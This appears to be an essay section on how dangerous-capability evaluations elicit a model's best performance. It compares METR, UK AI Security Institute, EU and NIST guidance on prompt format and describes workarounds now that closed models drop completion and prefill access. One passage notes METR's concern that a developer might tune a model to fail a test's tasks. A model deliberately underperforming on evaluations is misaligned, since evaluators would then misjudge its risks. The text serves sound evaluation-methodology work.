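METR (2024), an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines for measuring what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work. Evaluators improve the set-up on a development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set. If several versions of the model or its software exist, they should use the one that performs best, or justify testing only some of them. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR describes its advice as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

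The guidelines sort failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. The evaluator may repair them even on the test set, or count the run as a success.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to reduce them on the development set, but must leave the ones that appear in the final test.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one kind of task and may hurt on another. The evaluator can repair them in the final test, or make a reasonable attempt on the development set and let the remaining failures stand.

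METR's guidelines mention prompt format only as a source of bugs, for example when software formats a prompt wrongly and cuts off the instructions. They don't discuss document and chat framing. A failure caused by a missing template marker would clearly be spurious by METR's definition. Laying out the prompt as a game record helps only with chess, which looks more like a tradeoff, so the evaluator should search for such layouts on the development set.

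The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes its own rules in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning and record negative results as well as positive ones. They also look for glaring failures and try to test every prompting technique that might help. The institute names prompt design as part of this work but doesn't mention prompt format.

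The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one appendix requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimize under-elicitation. The methods must also match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A single score can't easily do both, so the requirement seems to call for one result in the format where the model performs best and another in the format used in deployment. The institute's list of example measures includes prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but not format.

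NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests. The Network based its own guidance partly on this draft. The draft addresses format more directly than METR or the AI Security Institute does. It lists prompt formatting among the decisions in a test's design, suggests adjusting the formatting to suit the model, and warns that a misconfigured chat template can degrade a model without any obvious sign in the average score. It doesn't advise evaluators to try a task in both framings, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still test a model only through chat messages.

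### Closed models and retired models

An evaluator can send any string to an open-weights model. The companies that sell access to closed models have been removing this option.

In 2023 OpenAI labelled its Completions API, which continues a plain string, "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models there. OpenAI's list of retirement dates, *Deprecations*, gave a shutdown date of September 28, 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among the models awaiting shutdown, so gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which produced the best-known chess results, is almost certainly gone. Nobody outside OpenAI can now give it the chat-style prompts that would have made the original comparison fair.

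OpenAI also plans to shut down other models from the chess experiments, including o3 on December 11, 2026, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. It is ending self-service fine-tuning as well. Organizations that had never used the service have been unable to start since May 2026, and active customers can't create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Outside evaluators will then have no self-service way to check whether training closes a performance gap between prompt formats in OpenAI's models.

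Anthropic's models used to let an evaluator prefill the start of an answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that this ended with Claude Mythos Preview and the Claude 4.6 models, which return an error if the last message is a partial reply. Of the current models the guide covers, only Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms the restriction for the company's newest models. It also warns that their reasoning counts towards the token limit, so a low limit can end a reply before any text appears.

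Several substitutes are still available through a chat service:

1. Put the document inside the message. The evaluator asks for the continuation and nothing else:

```
Continue this chess game record. Write only the next move.

[Event "Club Championship"]
[Result "*"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

2. Give solved examples as earlier turns. Anthropic's restriction applies only to the last message, so the evaluator can still write replies for the assistant earlier in the conversation.
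3. Ask the model to copy the document into its reply before continuing. This helped GPT-4o at chess.
4. Tell the model that its reply was interrupted, quote the last part and ask it to carry on. Anthropic suggests this for resuming a reply, and an evaluator could use it with a supplied opening.

A document placed inside a chat message is still a chat prompt. The template's markers surround it, and the assistant may comment on the text or refuse to continue it. Evaluators should therefore label the result as coming from a document inside a chat message, not as a document-framing score. To check how well this format substitutes for the bare document, they could run both on several open-weight models. If the scores are close, the substitute is probably adequate, although a closed model may have been trained very differently. Outside evaluators can also ask the developer for direct access to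 a base model, which would let them test the bare document on that model.

### Whether a best-format score describes anyone

A natural objection to best-format scores is that they don't reflect how people use models. Customers who want a database query don't first write eight layouts and test them on 295 questions with known answers. If a company's users will get 54% accuracy, a headline score of 68% would mislead the company.

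The objection is right for product decisions, where evaluators should report results for the deployed format. But risk assessments have to consider the people who try hardest to draw out a model's capabilities. METR gives several reasons for measuring more than a model's default performance: someone may steal or modify the model, users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches, and a developer might have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in a test. Also, once one person finds a good prompt layout, everyone else can copy it.

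The size of the search should still depend partly on whom the evaluator is worried about. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing power. An evaluator could report the score after one attempt at a sensible prompt, after an afternoon's work and after fine-tuning. Too high an estimate could delay a useful model or lead to unnecessary restrictions. METR (2024) therefore designed its example test protocol to avoid being overly conservative.

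For most tasks, a best-format score overstates capability if it counts each question as solved when the model gets it right under *any* format. On four-option questions, a model that guesses independently under ten formats would "solve" 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, of them, but a user without the answers couldn't tell which of the ten replies to believe. Some tasks do let the user check each attempt, for example by running a program to see whether it breaks into a test system. An attacker can then try all ten formats and keep whatever works, so for those tasks, counting a success under any format measures the threat realistically.
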